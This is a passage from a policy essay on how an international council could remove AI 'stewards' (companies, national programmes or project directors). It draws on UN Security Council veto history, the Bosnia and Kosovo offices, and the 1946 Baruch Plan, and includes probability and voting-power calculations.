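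Opponents who cannot close an office can still try to shrink it. The head of the mission told the Council in April that the UN's financial crisis had forced the mission to cut its filled posts by almost 30%. The mission's proposed budget for the following year was 8.6%, or about $4 million, lower, and the American representative wanted further cuts. An AI inspectorate that depended on annual contributions would face the same pressure, even if its mandate looked secure.

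Kosovo's government has gone further and tried to remove individuals. In December 2026 it declared two members of UNMIK's staff and one Russian official unwelcome, accused them of threatening the country's security and gave them 48 hours to leave. The UN, which had received no notice and learned of the decision from social media, replied that a government cannot expel its personnel in this way.

Replacing the head of the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) is much easier than closing the mission. Under Resolution 1244, the Secretary-General appoints the head in consultation with the Council, and no vote is required. A new head took over in January 2026 without reopening the argument over whether the mission should continue. If the head abused the position, the Secretary-General could presumably appoint someone else even if Russia objected.

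The governments that founded an AI project could copy this split by letting an official outside the council dismiss the director, while the council kept the power to close the project. A patron would then have to put pressure on the official, who might be vulnerable to it if appointed as the Secretary-General is, with the permanent members' approval.

### The High Representative in Bosnia

The 1995 peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side. The office's powers grew to include imposing laws and dismissing public officials, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains.

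The Peace Implementation Council, rather than the Security Council, chooses the High Representative. It is a group of governments and organizations that supports the agreement, and it acts through its Steering Board. In May 2021 the High Representative, Valentin Inzko, announced that he would leave in August, and the board designated the German politician Christian Schmidt to succeed him.

Russia argued that the Security Council's part in appointing a High Representative was "irreplaceable", according to the Council's record of the debate. Russia and China offered a compromise in which the Council would agree to Schmidt's appointment until July 31, 2022, when the office would close. The Associated Press reported in *UN council rejects Russian bid to get rid of Bosnia high rep* (Local 10, 2021) that their draft would also have stripped the High Representative of his powers immediately.

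On July 22, 2021, Russia and China voted for the draft and the other thirteen Council members abstained, according to the UN summary of the meeting. Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021) had noted the day before that the draft did not seem to have the support it needed.

Nobody vetoed the draft, because it got only two of fifteen votes and would have failed under almost any voting rule. The vote therefore doesn't show that the Western permanent members kept the office open against the wishes of the rest, although they could have done so with a veto if Russia and China had found seven more votes.

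Schmidt took office without the Security Council's approval. Russia, China and Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia, refused to recognize him. If the Western governments had accepted that the Council had to approve each High Representative, Russia could have kept the post empty, as happened in Trieste. The Western governments avoided a likely Russian veto, much as the United States had avoided a Soviet one in 1986 when it ended the Pacific trust.

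The international community had agreed on five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia had to meet before the office closed. In *Supporting the stability and security of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021), the UK government said that the Council would set a dangerous precedent by abandoning them.

Conditions like these let an office close when its work is done rather than on a fixed date. But Bosnia had made no progress on them, according to the High Representative's latest report to the Council, as described in 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. In the report, the High Representative blames much of the obstruction in the country's institutions on the ruling circles in Republika Srpska, who want the office closed. The assessment may be accurate, but it comes from the office that would close if the conditions were met.

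An AI steward whose mandate ended "when the technology was safe" would be in a similar position. It would know more about its systems than anyone else and would have an interest in reporting that the danger remained.

The Security Council played no part in Schmidt's departure in 2026. He announced his resignation in May, and 24 Chasa, citing the Bulgarian news agency BTA, attributes it to pressure from the Trump administration. Russia and China had opposed him for five years without result. Once the United States, one of the office's main supporters, wanted him out, he left within two months, without a vote on his conduct.

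The supporters then couldn't agree on a successor. The United States and Italy proposed the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, but the European members of the board rejected him. France and Germany proposed the French diplomat René Troccaz, whom the United States did not support. According to Mondo's *Minić*, a report based on the Russian news agency TASS, the American embassy refused to consider anyone but Zanardi Landi.

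On June 30 the board's ambassadors in Sarajevo made Louis Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, the acting High Representative. They gave themselves until July 14 to choose a permanent one, missed the deadline, and announced that Crishock would continue until they agreed on someone. He was still in office at the start of December, according to Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*.

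The board has no formal great-power veto like the Security Council's, but its members need to agree, so a disagreement has much the same effect as a veto. The arrangement suits the United States, because one of its diplomats holds the office for as long as the disagreement lasts. The ambassadors did avoid a vacancy. A treaty on AI could prevent both a vacancy and an advantage for one country by naming in advance an acting director from a country with no candidate for the permanent post.

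### Mandates that expire

The European Union's military force in Bosnia, EUFOR, has a one-year mandate that ends unless the Security Council renews it. The Council renewed it unanimously in late October 2026, 24 Chasa reported. Russia and China again questioned whether the High Representative's office should exist, but they voted to keep the force. Either could have ended the force's mandate by voting no, but in 2021 they could not close the High Representative's office even by voting together.

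Expiring mandates often survive for years, as EUFOR's has. They are most at risk when a permanent member wants to stop something the office is doing, as happened with two groups of investigators.

The Council created the first of them in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It was a joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The investigators blamed some attacks on the Islamic State group and others on the Syrian government, an ally of Russia. In 2017 they concluded that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

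Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate that year, which ended the inquiry even though other members wanted it to continue. Russian diplomats argued that the work was unsound, partly because the investigators had not visited the town, and that was a fair point about the evidence.

The Council lost its means of naming those responsible. A separate OPCW mission could still establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but it was not tasked with identifying the attacker. In 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, gave the organization that task. Its new team has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Russia rejects the team's authority, and the team does not work for the Security Council as the old inquiry did.

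The second group was a panel of experts that had monitored the UN's sanctions on North Korea since 2009, under a mandate that the Council renewed every year. By 2024 the panel was looking into reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia vetoed the renewal that year.

The sanctions stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Russia had wanted the Council to review them regularly, which would have created a chance for them to lapse. The Council therefore needed American consent to end the sanctions and Russian consent to keep the monitors.

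Later in 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up a monitoring team of their own. It can publish what it finds, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. Governments that doubted American intelligence could rely on the old panel partly because it included Russian and Chinese experts.

The UN Secretary-General also has a term that expires, and a permanent member can prevent a second one without giving a reason. The Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General during a term. In 1950 the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, but the General Assembly extended his tenure by three years without the Council's recommendation. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, and the Council chose Kofi Annan instead. China blocked Kurt Waldheim's attempt at a third term sixteen times in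 1981, according to Hindustan Times' *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*. In the 2026 selection, ten secret straw polls had produced no result by the beginning of December, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven members in favour and four against, but two of the four were permanent members. António Guterres's term was due to end on December 31, and Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, pointed out that the Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on a successor. Some diplomats expected one of his deputies to act as a caretaker.

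### How deadlock affects each office

| Office | If the Council decides nothing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Trieste | The post stays empty | Never filled |
| UN mission in Kosovo | It continues | Open in late 2026, though the United States wants to close it |
| High Representative in Bosnia | It continues | Draft to close it failed in 2021, with 2 votes in favour |
| EU force in Bosnia | It ends after a year | Renewed unanimously in 2026 |
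| Syria chemical weapons inquiry | It ends | Closed after a Russian veto in 2017 |
| North Korea sanctions panel | It ends | Closed after a Russian veto in 2024 |
| Secretary-General | The term ends, with no rule for a vacancy | No successor by early December 2026 |

One permanent member's veto could keep an open-ended office in place or let an expiring one lapse, regardless of the officeholder's conduct. The United States argues against the Kosovo mission on the grounds that it has finished its work, while the mission's defenders mostly talk about Serbia and the safety of Kosovo's minorities. Doing their job seems to have hurt the investigators in Syria, who lost their mandate soon after blaming an ally of a permanent member.

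The Council's default rules were almost the reverse of what a body that removes stewards would need. One veto-holder could protect the mandate of the Kosovo administrators, who had power over people, and one could end the mandates of the Syria and North Korea investigators, who only watched and reported. For AI, it would make more sense for the steward's mandate to expire unless renewed, and for the inspectors' mandate to continue unless the council ends it. A steward's patron would then have to persuade every other veto-holder to renew the steward's mandate, and it could not dismiss the inspectors alone.

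The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used an expiring rule, which let one member block the continued lifting of sanctions. A rival can use such a rule against a steward who has done nothing wrong. China might end a competent director's mandate to win concessions on chip exports, and the United States might do the same to a director it found too independent.

Who takes over also matters. Willing governments replaced both groups of investigators within a year, because much of the evidence was available from satellite images, intercepted shipments, witnesses and samples. Outsiders would find it much harder to replace AI inspectors who had lost access. A training run takes place inside a building, and satellites can show how much power the building uses but not what the system inside can do.

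## Would vetoes protect the stewards most in need of removal?

Suppose a treaty lets AI stewards stay in place until a council votes to remove them, and gives each of the council's five permanent members a veto. The main objection is that the vetoes would protect the stewards most in need of removal.

1. The most dangerous AI steward is one with a great power behind it.
2. That great power is a permanent member of the council, either as the steward itself or as the steward's patron.
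3. A single permanent member can defeat a motion to remove the steward by voting no.
4. The council therefore cannot remove the most dangerous stewards, though it may be able to remove others.

A steward based in a great power is more dangerous for two reasons. The country can supply more electricity, chips and money than a small one could, so the steward's AI is likely to be more capable. It can also stop others from intervening. If a company in a country of five million people abused an advanced AI system, larger states could cut off its chips or, as a last resort, seize the data centre, but nobody could seize one in the United States or China without risking a war.

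Those great powers would probably have vetoes. Scher and colleagues say most frontier AI development is centred in the United States and China, and they give both countries the first seats on their council so that its decisions reflect geopolitical realities. Any council that needs the leading AI powers to join has the same reason to favour them. The governments with vetoes would then be the ones most likely to control advanced AI or to have its developers in their territory.

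The argument's weakest assumption is that a permanent member would use its veto to protect a steward. A company that abused its control of advanced AI might threaten its own government before any other, and Washington could want an American company's board removed more urgently than Paris did. But Washington could usually act through its own courts and regulators, without an international vote. Most cases that reached the council would therefore be ones in which the host government had declined to act or was itself the steward, and a veto is more likely in those cases than in an average one.

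### How much five vetoes change the odds

If each of the fifteen members votes yes or no, the votes can split in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways. If nine votes are enough and nobody has a veto, a motion passes in 9,949 of them, or 30.4%. If the five permanent members have vetoes, a motion needs all five of their votes and at least four from the ten elected members, so it passes in only 848, or 2.6%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because counting every split once assumes that each member tosses a coin, regardless of the evidence or what its allies do. Real members hear the same evidence, often vote in blocs, and have usually discussed a draft at length before voting. They can also abstain. If each member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, 3.1% of motions pass without vetoes and 1.0% pass with them. The vetoes then block two-thirds of the motions that would otherwise pass, compared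 with more than nine-tenths in the coin-tossing model.

Suppose a removal is justified, the evidence is strong, and most governments accept it. If each of the five permanent members backs the removal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even when no member has a special reason to protect the steward, the council would fail to remove about four bad stewards in ten.

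If one of the five is the steward's patron and backs removal with probability 0.05, the chance that all five agree falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. Finding the nine votes is hardly an obstacle in either case, because if each elected member is also 90% likely to vote yes, the chance that fewer than four of the ten do so is about one in 100,000.

The table shows what happens if fewer members have vetoes, with the patron always among those that do.

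| Members with a veto | Yes/no splits that pass | Chance of a justified removal, no patron | Chance of a justified removal, one patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,949 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One | 6,476 | 90% | 5% |
| Two | 4,096 | 81% | 4.5% |
| Five | 848 | 59% | 3.3% |

Taking the veto away from four of the five permanent members makes a steward without a patron much easier to remove, but it has almost no effect on a steward whose patron is the fifth. A reform that cut the number of vetoes but let the two leading AI powers keep theirs would therefore do little to make the stewards they protect easier to remove.

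The result depends more on the patron's attitude than on the assumption of independence. If the same evidence tends to persuade all the permanent members together, the 59% could rise as high as 90%, but the figure for a steward with a patron can't rise above 5% because the patron still has to agree. A patron with a 0.5 probability of agreeing would raise the chance of removal to 33%.

### Veto players and voting power

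In the political scientist George Tsebelis's general theory of institutions like this one, a veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, but it doesn't always make change harder. If the newcomer's preferences lie between those of the existing veto players, any change that satisfies all of them will also satisfy the newcomer.

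Removal is a choice between two outcomes, so under the theory the veto player least willing to remove the steward decides. If the United States would remove an American company's board only for an attack on American soil, that is the council's effective standard for American companies, whatever standard the treaty sets. Britain's veto would make no difference if Britain were always more willing than the United States to remove the board.

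Tsebelis's theory is about how hard it is to leave the status quo. In ordinary politics the status quo is often worth preserving, as with a constitution or a tax law that businesses have planned around. Keeping a steward of advanced AI in office preserves much less, because the steward's systems may improve a great deal during a year of deadlock. The council could then face a more powerful steward than the one it first considered.

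In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure the power of individual voters. They looked at every order in which the fifteen members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the member whose vote first gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal. A member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three from the other nine elected members, 8! ways to order the members before it, and 6! ways to order those after it. Dividing 84 × 8! × 6! by the 15! possible orders gives each elected member 0.19% of the voting power. The ten elected members together have 1.9%, and each permanent member has 19.6%, about 105 times an elected member's share. Without vetoes, each of the fifteen would have 6.7%.

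The index does not account for what members want, so it cannot predict a vote about a particular steward. It is more useful for comparing how much protection different members could give. A motion passes in 848 of the possible splits, and a permanent member could defeat it in all of them by switching to no, while an elected member could do so in only 84. An AI company looking for protection would do much better to cultivate one permanent member than several elected ones.

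### Who has cast vetoes, and for whom

The Security Council's record is some guide to how a patron would behave. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, two of them in private meetings about the choice of a Secretary-General. In 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft on the Strait of Hormuz, which *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) includes in its totals for early April. In September they vetoed an American draft to extend a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, and in October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara. These five vetoes bring the total to at least 323, leaving out the two private ones.

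| Permanent member | Vetoes by the end of October 2026 | On applications for UN membership | Most frequent subject since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 158 | 51 | Syria |
| United States | 94 | 7 | Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | Southern Africa |
| China | 23 | 2 | Syria |
| France | 18 | 0 | South Africa and Namibia |

These totals include only votes that decided the outcome. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's no vote does not count as a veto if the draft lacked the necessary votes anyway. Newspapers sometimes call such votes vetoes, as in Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war*, about a March 2026 vote in which the draft had only four votes in favour.

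There is no official count of vetoes that protected the vetoing state or a friend, but the subjects of the vetoed drafts allow a rough one. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) sorts 57 drafts vetoed between 2000 and September 2025 by situation. The United States vetoed 17 on the Palestinian question, which mostly concerned Israel's conduct. Russia vetoed 18 on Syria, whose government was its ally, and four on Ukraine, where its own conduct was at issue. Together these make up 39 of the 57, or 68%.

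A looser definition that also counts the drafts on Palestinian membership, North Korea, Georgia, Venezuela, Zimbabwe, Myanmar, Mali, Yemen and Bosnia brings the total to 50, or 88%. Some of these additions are debatable, since Russia and China were not equally close to all the governments involved, but under either definition most vetoes since 2000 have shielded somebody.

Britain's record is the most one-sided. Every draft resolution it vetoed was about Britain itself, one of its colonies or a government it was on good terms with. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists 30 British vetoes, of which 17 concern South Africa, Namibia or South African attacks on neighbouring countries. Seven concern Southern Rhodesia, then a British colony. Two date from the Suez crisis of 1956, one from the Falklands War, and three from American military action against Libya and Panama.

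The Soviet Union's early vetoes are harder to fit into this pattern. It used 51 of them to keep countries out of the UN, mainly in response to what it saw as a Western effort to exclude Eastern European states. The Western Sahara veto of October 2026 also fits poorly. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the American draft would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over the territory and ended the UN mission meant to prepare a referendum there. Russia has long favoured a referendum with independence as an option, so its veto could be taken as a defence of the inhabitants' right to choose.

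These shares show what vetoes are used for, not how often a patron protects its client. The Council had adopted 2,774 resolutions by February 2025, far more than the number of vetoed drafts. But few of those resolutions would have seriously harmed a permanent member or its friends. A motion to dismiss an AI steward is more like the drafts on Syria and Israel, which have often been vetoed.

Veto totals also understate protection because a patron that can win the vote doesn't need a veto. The United States cast its first veto only in March 1970. Security Council Report links the early pattern to the pro-Western majority in the General Assembly, which elects the Council's non-permanent members. In October 2026, the United States did not need to veto Russia's rival draft to extend the Western Sahara mission, because the draft received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions.

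Patrons also use the veto more readily when relations between the great powers are bad. From 1990 to 2014 they cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts, and from 2015 to 2024 they cast 47 on 37. Negotiators will probably write any treaty on AI stewards at a time of unusual cooperation, since otherwise they could not agree on one. A removal vote may well come at a worse time, perhaps because of an incident that has also damaged relations.

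### Vetoes that nobody casts

A permanent member can often get what it wants by letting others know it would vote no. Diplomats call this the hidden veto, or the pocket veto. Sponsors then either don't put their draft resolution to a vote or weaken it until the member stops objecting.

Lists of vetoes do not include vetoes that were only threatened or expected, but these also affect what states do. Security Council Report says the threat of a veto has helped to prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization because its members expected a Russian veto, and possibly a Chinese one. For much the same reason, Reagan did not take the end of the Pacific trust to the Council in 1986.

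Nobody knows how many such cases there are. The Council has a written record of a draft only if someone circulates it as an official document, and members usually do that only if they have some hope that it will pass. Some veto threats are explicit, but many are only hinted at informally, and two diplomats can leave the same meeting disagreeing about whether a third made a threat. Sponsors may also drop a draft because they never had nine votes, in which case the veto made no difference.

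Obstruction can also happen in committee. In September 2026 the committee on Iran sanctions could do no work because it had no chair, as Council members had not agreed on how to share out the chairs. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, China and Russia had also rejected eight experts the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel. The panel had already been without members for months when the two countries vetoed its extension.

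Suppose Kenya and Norway held elected seats and had good evidence that an American company acting as an AI steward had hidden a dangerous training run. They might draft a motion to replace the company's board. An American diplomat would then tell them that the United States would veto it and remind them that their universities depended on American chips. Kenya and Norway might settle for a resolution calling on all developers to be more open, which could pass by fifteen votes to none. The voting record would show a unanimous council and no attempt to dismiss the board.

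Russia has defended the veto by arguing that it forces members to compromise, and sometimes it does. If two governments disagree about how much computing power a training run may use, they can pick a figure in between. It is much harder to compromise on whether a steward stays in control. A council could impose extra inspections as a compromise, but the steward would stay in place, and the steward's patron would have to let the inspectors do their work.

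### National programmes, company boards and project directors

The worst case is a permanent member that runs its own national AI programme, because it would be voting on its own removal. The probability that it would agree to give up control is probably below 0.05. If it is 0.01, the chance of removal is less than 1%. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of vetoes includes Soviet vetoes on Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, American vetoes on Grenada and Panama, and Russian vetoes on Ukraine. In each case the state had used force abroad and then blocked the Council's response.

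Vetoes may also protect states without a permanent seat. India has never had a veto, but between 1957 and 1971 the Soviet Union vetoed six drafts that India did not want, on Kashmir, Goa and the 1971 war. If India ran a powerful national AI programme and abused it, its removal as steward might depend on which great power needed Indian support that year.

For a company board, the chance of removal depends on what the host government thinks of the company. If the White House relied on an American company's systems and supported its board, the chance would be about 3%, as in the example above. If American officials were evenly divided, it would be 33%. If they wanted the board out as much as everyone else did, it would be 59%, but they would have little reason to wait for the council when American law gave them other ways to act. An international vote would help most when the government was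 willing to see the board removed but lacked the legal power to dismiss it, or wanted to share the blame.

The United States might also protect a company it disliked, to keep foreign governments from deciding who runs American businesses. In June 2002 it vetoed a draft resolution on the UN mission in Bosnia because it did not want the new International Criminal Court to have jurisdiction over American peacekeepers. President Trump's rejection of global control of AI suggests that his administration would see a vote on an American company the same way.

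British and French companies have less certain protection. Neither country has cast a veto since December 23, 1989, when both joined the United States in vetoing a resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama. After so long, a veto would embarrass London or Paris more than Washington or Moscow. But neither government has recently had to choose between its reputation and control of something as valuable as a leading AI company.

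The director of a joint project would be the least likely of the three to have a patron at first. If appointing her required the agreement of all five permanent members, any candidate too close to one of them would probably fail. The search for a new UN Secretary-General shows how hard it can be to get that agreement. *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that each of the eight candidates faced opposition from at least one permanent member in the secret straw poll of November 30, 2026. The United States and Russia both opposed Rebeca Grynspan. Russia apparently considered her too close to the West, while the Trump administration disliked her calls to reform the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and to relieve developing countries' debts.

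A director could gain a patron after taking office by giving one government's scientists better access or overlooking that government's violations. Even without a patron, she might be hard to replace. If her dismissal took effect only once the council approved a successor, and each vote had a 59% chance of passing, both would pass only 35% of the time. A patron could veto every successor and claim to be concerned for the project's stability.

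### Great powers sometimes drop their clients

The figure of 0.05 assumes that the patron stays loyal, which does not always happen. Christian Schmidt lost American support in Bosnia in 2026 and soon left. Britain did not use its veto against the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, which the Council extended in 1968, or against the 1977 arms embargo on South Africa. According to Security Council Report, these were the only two sanctions regimes the Council authorized during the Cold War, and both had targets close to permanent members.

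But Britain still controlled how far the Council went. It let the sanctions on Rhodesia pass while vetoing seven other drafts on the colony, five of them alone. On both Rhodesia and South Africa, it allowed the measures it found acceptable and blocked the rest. Russia similarly let the Council set up the Syrian chemical weapons inquiry and later ended it.

This suggests that an AI steward's patron might well accept a reprimand, a fine or a temporary inspection. It might also accept an individual's departure if it were confident that a friendly successor would keep control of the same systems. Replacing the chief executive would then satisfy the council without changing the real source of danger, the company's relationship with the government.

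Some clients have weaker protection than others. China joined Russia in only 10 of its 18 vetoes on Syria, and it has abstained on several other drafts that Russia vetoed alone, including one on North Korea. A steward whose only ally was China might not get a veto on a matter China cared little about. American protection of Israel has been much steadier, lasting more than five decades under presidents of both parties.

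Public criticism seems to have little effect on the use of vetoes. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. The vetoing states have so far chosen to speak at these meetings. On October 1, 2026, a Chinese diplomat told the Assembly that his country had vetoed the Iran panel to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and he blamed the United States for the impasse because it had abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), a reprint from UN News, notes that such a debate cannot override a veto. Security Council Report finds that the meetings have made vetoes more transparent but have not reduced them.

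If patrons abandoned their clients one time in five, the chance of a justified removal would be 13%, four times higher than in the original example but still low. Vetoes can also delay removal for years. Britain and the United States were still casting vetoes over Namibia twelve years after their first. A government that relied on a steward's AI for its defence and economy would probably find the steward harder to give up after twelve years than at the start.

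### Stewards without a patron

A steward can do serious harm without the backing of a great power. Someone who stole a copy of an advanced model could use it for cyberattacks from almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. So a council that could act only against stewards outside the great powers would still have important work to do.

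A veto-holding council might be fairly good at removing dangerous stewards, because its permanent members all have an interest in keeping dangerous AI out of other people's hands. If each of five permanent members independently backed a removal with probability 0.98, all five would agree about 90% of the time. Vetoes would then do little harm, and they may persuade the great powers to take part.

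How much this matters depends on which stewards pose the danger. If stewards with a patron and stewards without one each pose half of the total danger, then using the original figures of 3% and 59%, the council would remove stewards who account for about 31% of it. If stewards with patrons posed four-fifths of the danger, the figure would fall to 14%. Nobody can measure these proportions, but as long as the most capable systems are in the United States and China, stewards with patrons seem likely to pose the larger share.

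The rule would also change the proportions. A steward that knew one veto could save it would have a strong reason to find a patron. It might offer a permanent member early access to its models, a share of its profits or help with weapons research. Governments already make roughly similar bargains. In the Security Council's debate on the Iran panel in September 2026, The National reported, the British ambassador accused Russia of helping Iran and North Korea evade sanctions while receiving Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine. Russia had already vetoed the panel monitoring North Korea and was now vetoing the one for Iran. An AI company in a small country could offer much more than drones, and it would find a patron more easily as its systems became more capable.

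## Why might the great powers need to hold the veto anyway?

Someone could accept that vetoes would shield many dangerous stewards and still want the great powers to hold a veto. Without one, the leading AI states might refuse to join the council, or join and then ignore its decisions. A council without vetoes could also dismiss a good steward who had made enemies of most governments.

### Would they join without it?

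The permanent members got the veto by refusing to create the UN without it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, and smaller states criticized it at the San Francisco conference that spring. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, wanted to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. The great powers replied that they could not accept the duty of keeping the peace if other states could commit them to action they opposed.

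Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, told the conference that its members could go home and boast of defeating the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. Evatt's amendment lost by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions.

A great power that loses a vote it cannot block might leave the organization, as Japan had already done at the League of Nations. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, in northeastern China, by 42 votes to one. The one vote against was Japan's, and it did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute. A month later Japan announced it was leaving the League, and it kept the Pacific islands it governed under a League mandate.

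The leading AI states could walk out in the same way and take the AI with them. Scher and colleagues write that the strategic interests of the United States and China "must be accommodated" in any agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. They expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that hold out. They acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan. An American president who had to defend that loss in Congress would find it even harder to explain why foreign governments could dismiss the board of an American company.

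This argument supports a veto for the states that host the most capable AI, not for all five of the Second World War victors that hold one on the Security Council. Britain, France and Russia would need another claim to a veto, such as their nuclear weapons.

Participation is also worth less if members can't be made to give anything up. In the earlier example, where stewards with and without a patron each pose half of the danger, a council with five vetoes would remove about 31% of it. A council without vetoes would remove nearly all of it if the great powers joined and obeyed. Even if a boycotted council could remove nobody, the council without vetoes would do better on average as long as the chance of the great powers joining was above 31%. But if they joined and still refused to give up their own stewards, the council could remove only the stewards without patrons, and that chance would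 have to be above 62%. The value of abolishing the veto therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could enforce the votes.

### The atomic bomb and the veto

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its veto over atomic energy, a technology in which it led the world. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognize misuse.

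An agency with the same powers over AI would be an AI steward. The Commission's second report, in 1947, described the agency's ownership of materials and plants as "a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly". Baruch did not explain who could dismiss the agency's managers. The argument over the veto was about punishing states that broke the treaty, which is closer to removing a government as steward than to firing a director.

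Baruch's list of offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible, but any permanent member could veto it in the Security Council. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, adding that he was concerned with the veto only in atomic matters.

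His reason was that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, also wanted automatic punishment, by majority vote of the Security Council. He argued in a letter to Baruch, held in the U.S. State Department's atomic energy files, that fear of punishment was the only promising way to make states want to comply.

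Andrei Gromyko answered on June 19 with a Soviet plan to ban atomic weapons first and work out the controls later. A cable, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, reported that his speech stressed unanimity but did not deal explicitly with the veto. He seems to have been blunter elsewhere. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes him as saying, "The veto should be retained in any circumstances."

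China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of Baruch at the same meeting. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

At a private committee meeting on July 31, reported in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko said the Soviet plan relied on the Security Council to act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. He thought the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

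Baruch also had critics in his own government. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Truman on July 23 that the veto question was "irrelevant and should never have been raised", according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. He was more worried about how American policy looked from Moscow. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked Truman to imagine that Russia had the atomic bomb, long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast, and the United States did not. He wanted to negotiate a fixed sequence of steps towards international control.

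In September Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. In October Baruch publicly called Wallace's account of the plan either misinformation or "complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse. An editor's note in *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* recounts the quarrel.

### The vote of December 1946

Baruch submitted his final recommendations on December 5. On December 17 Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate and said he needed more time to study them. That may have been true, since he had sent Moscow the text only the day before (Gromyko 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).

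On December 30, ten states on the Commission, including Britain, France and China, voted to adopt a report calling for a treaty under which no veto could protect a wilful violator. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune).

Some delegations had sought wording that would have the same effect without using the word "veto". Gromyko objected to the substance and asked the Commission to delete the clause. A few days earlier Baruch had said that only would-be violators wanted a veto, and Gromyko called such statements "light-minded".

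Gromyko made an important concession when he agreed that the inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority vote where appropriate, so that no government could veto their daily work. On this point, the Soviet position under Stalin was more flexible than the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which lets the United States or China block inspections.

Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. Gromyko could just as well have taken it as a warning, because only Poland had sided with the Soviet Union, and without the veto a similar majority would decide on sanctions.

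He made his fullest case to the Security Council on February 14, 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the Council could not abandon the unanimity rule for one subject without undermining the organization. He also thought the American proposal implied that the great powers were the most likely violators, which would spread suspicion among states that had to cooperate. He called the idea that unanimity might prevent action against violators groundless, and said only naive people would believe it.

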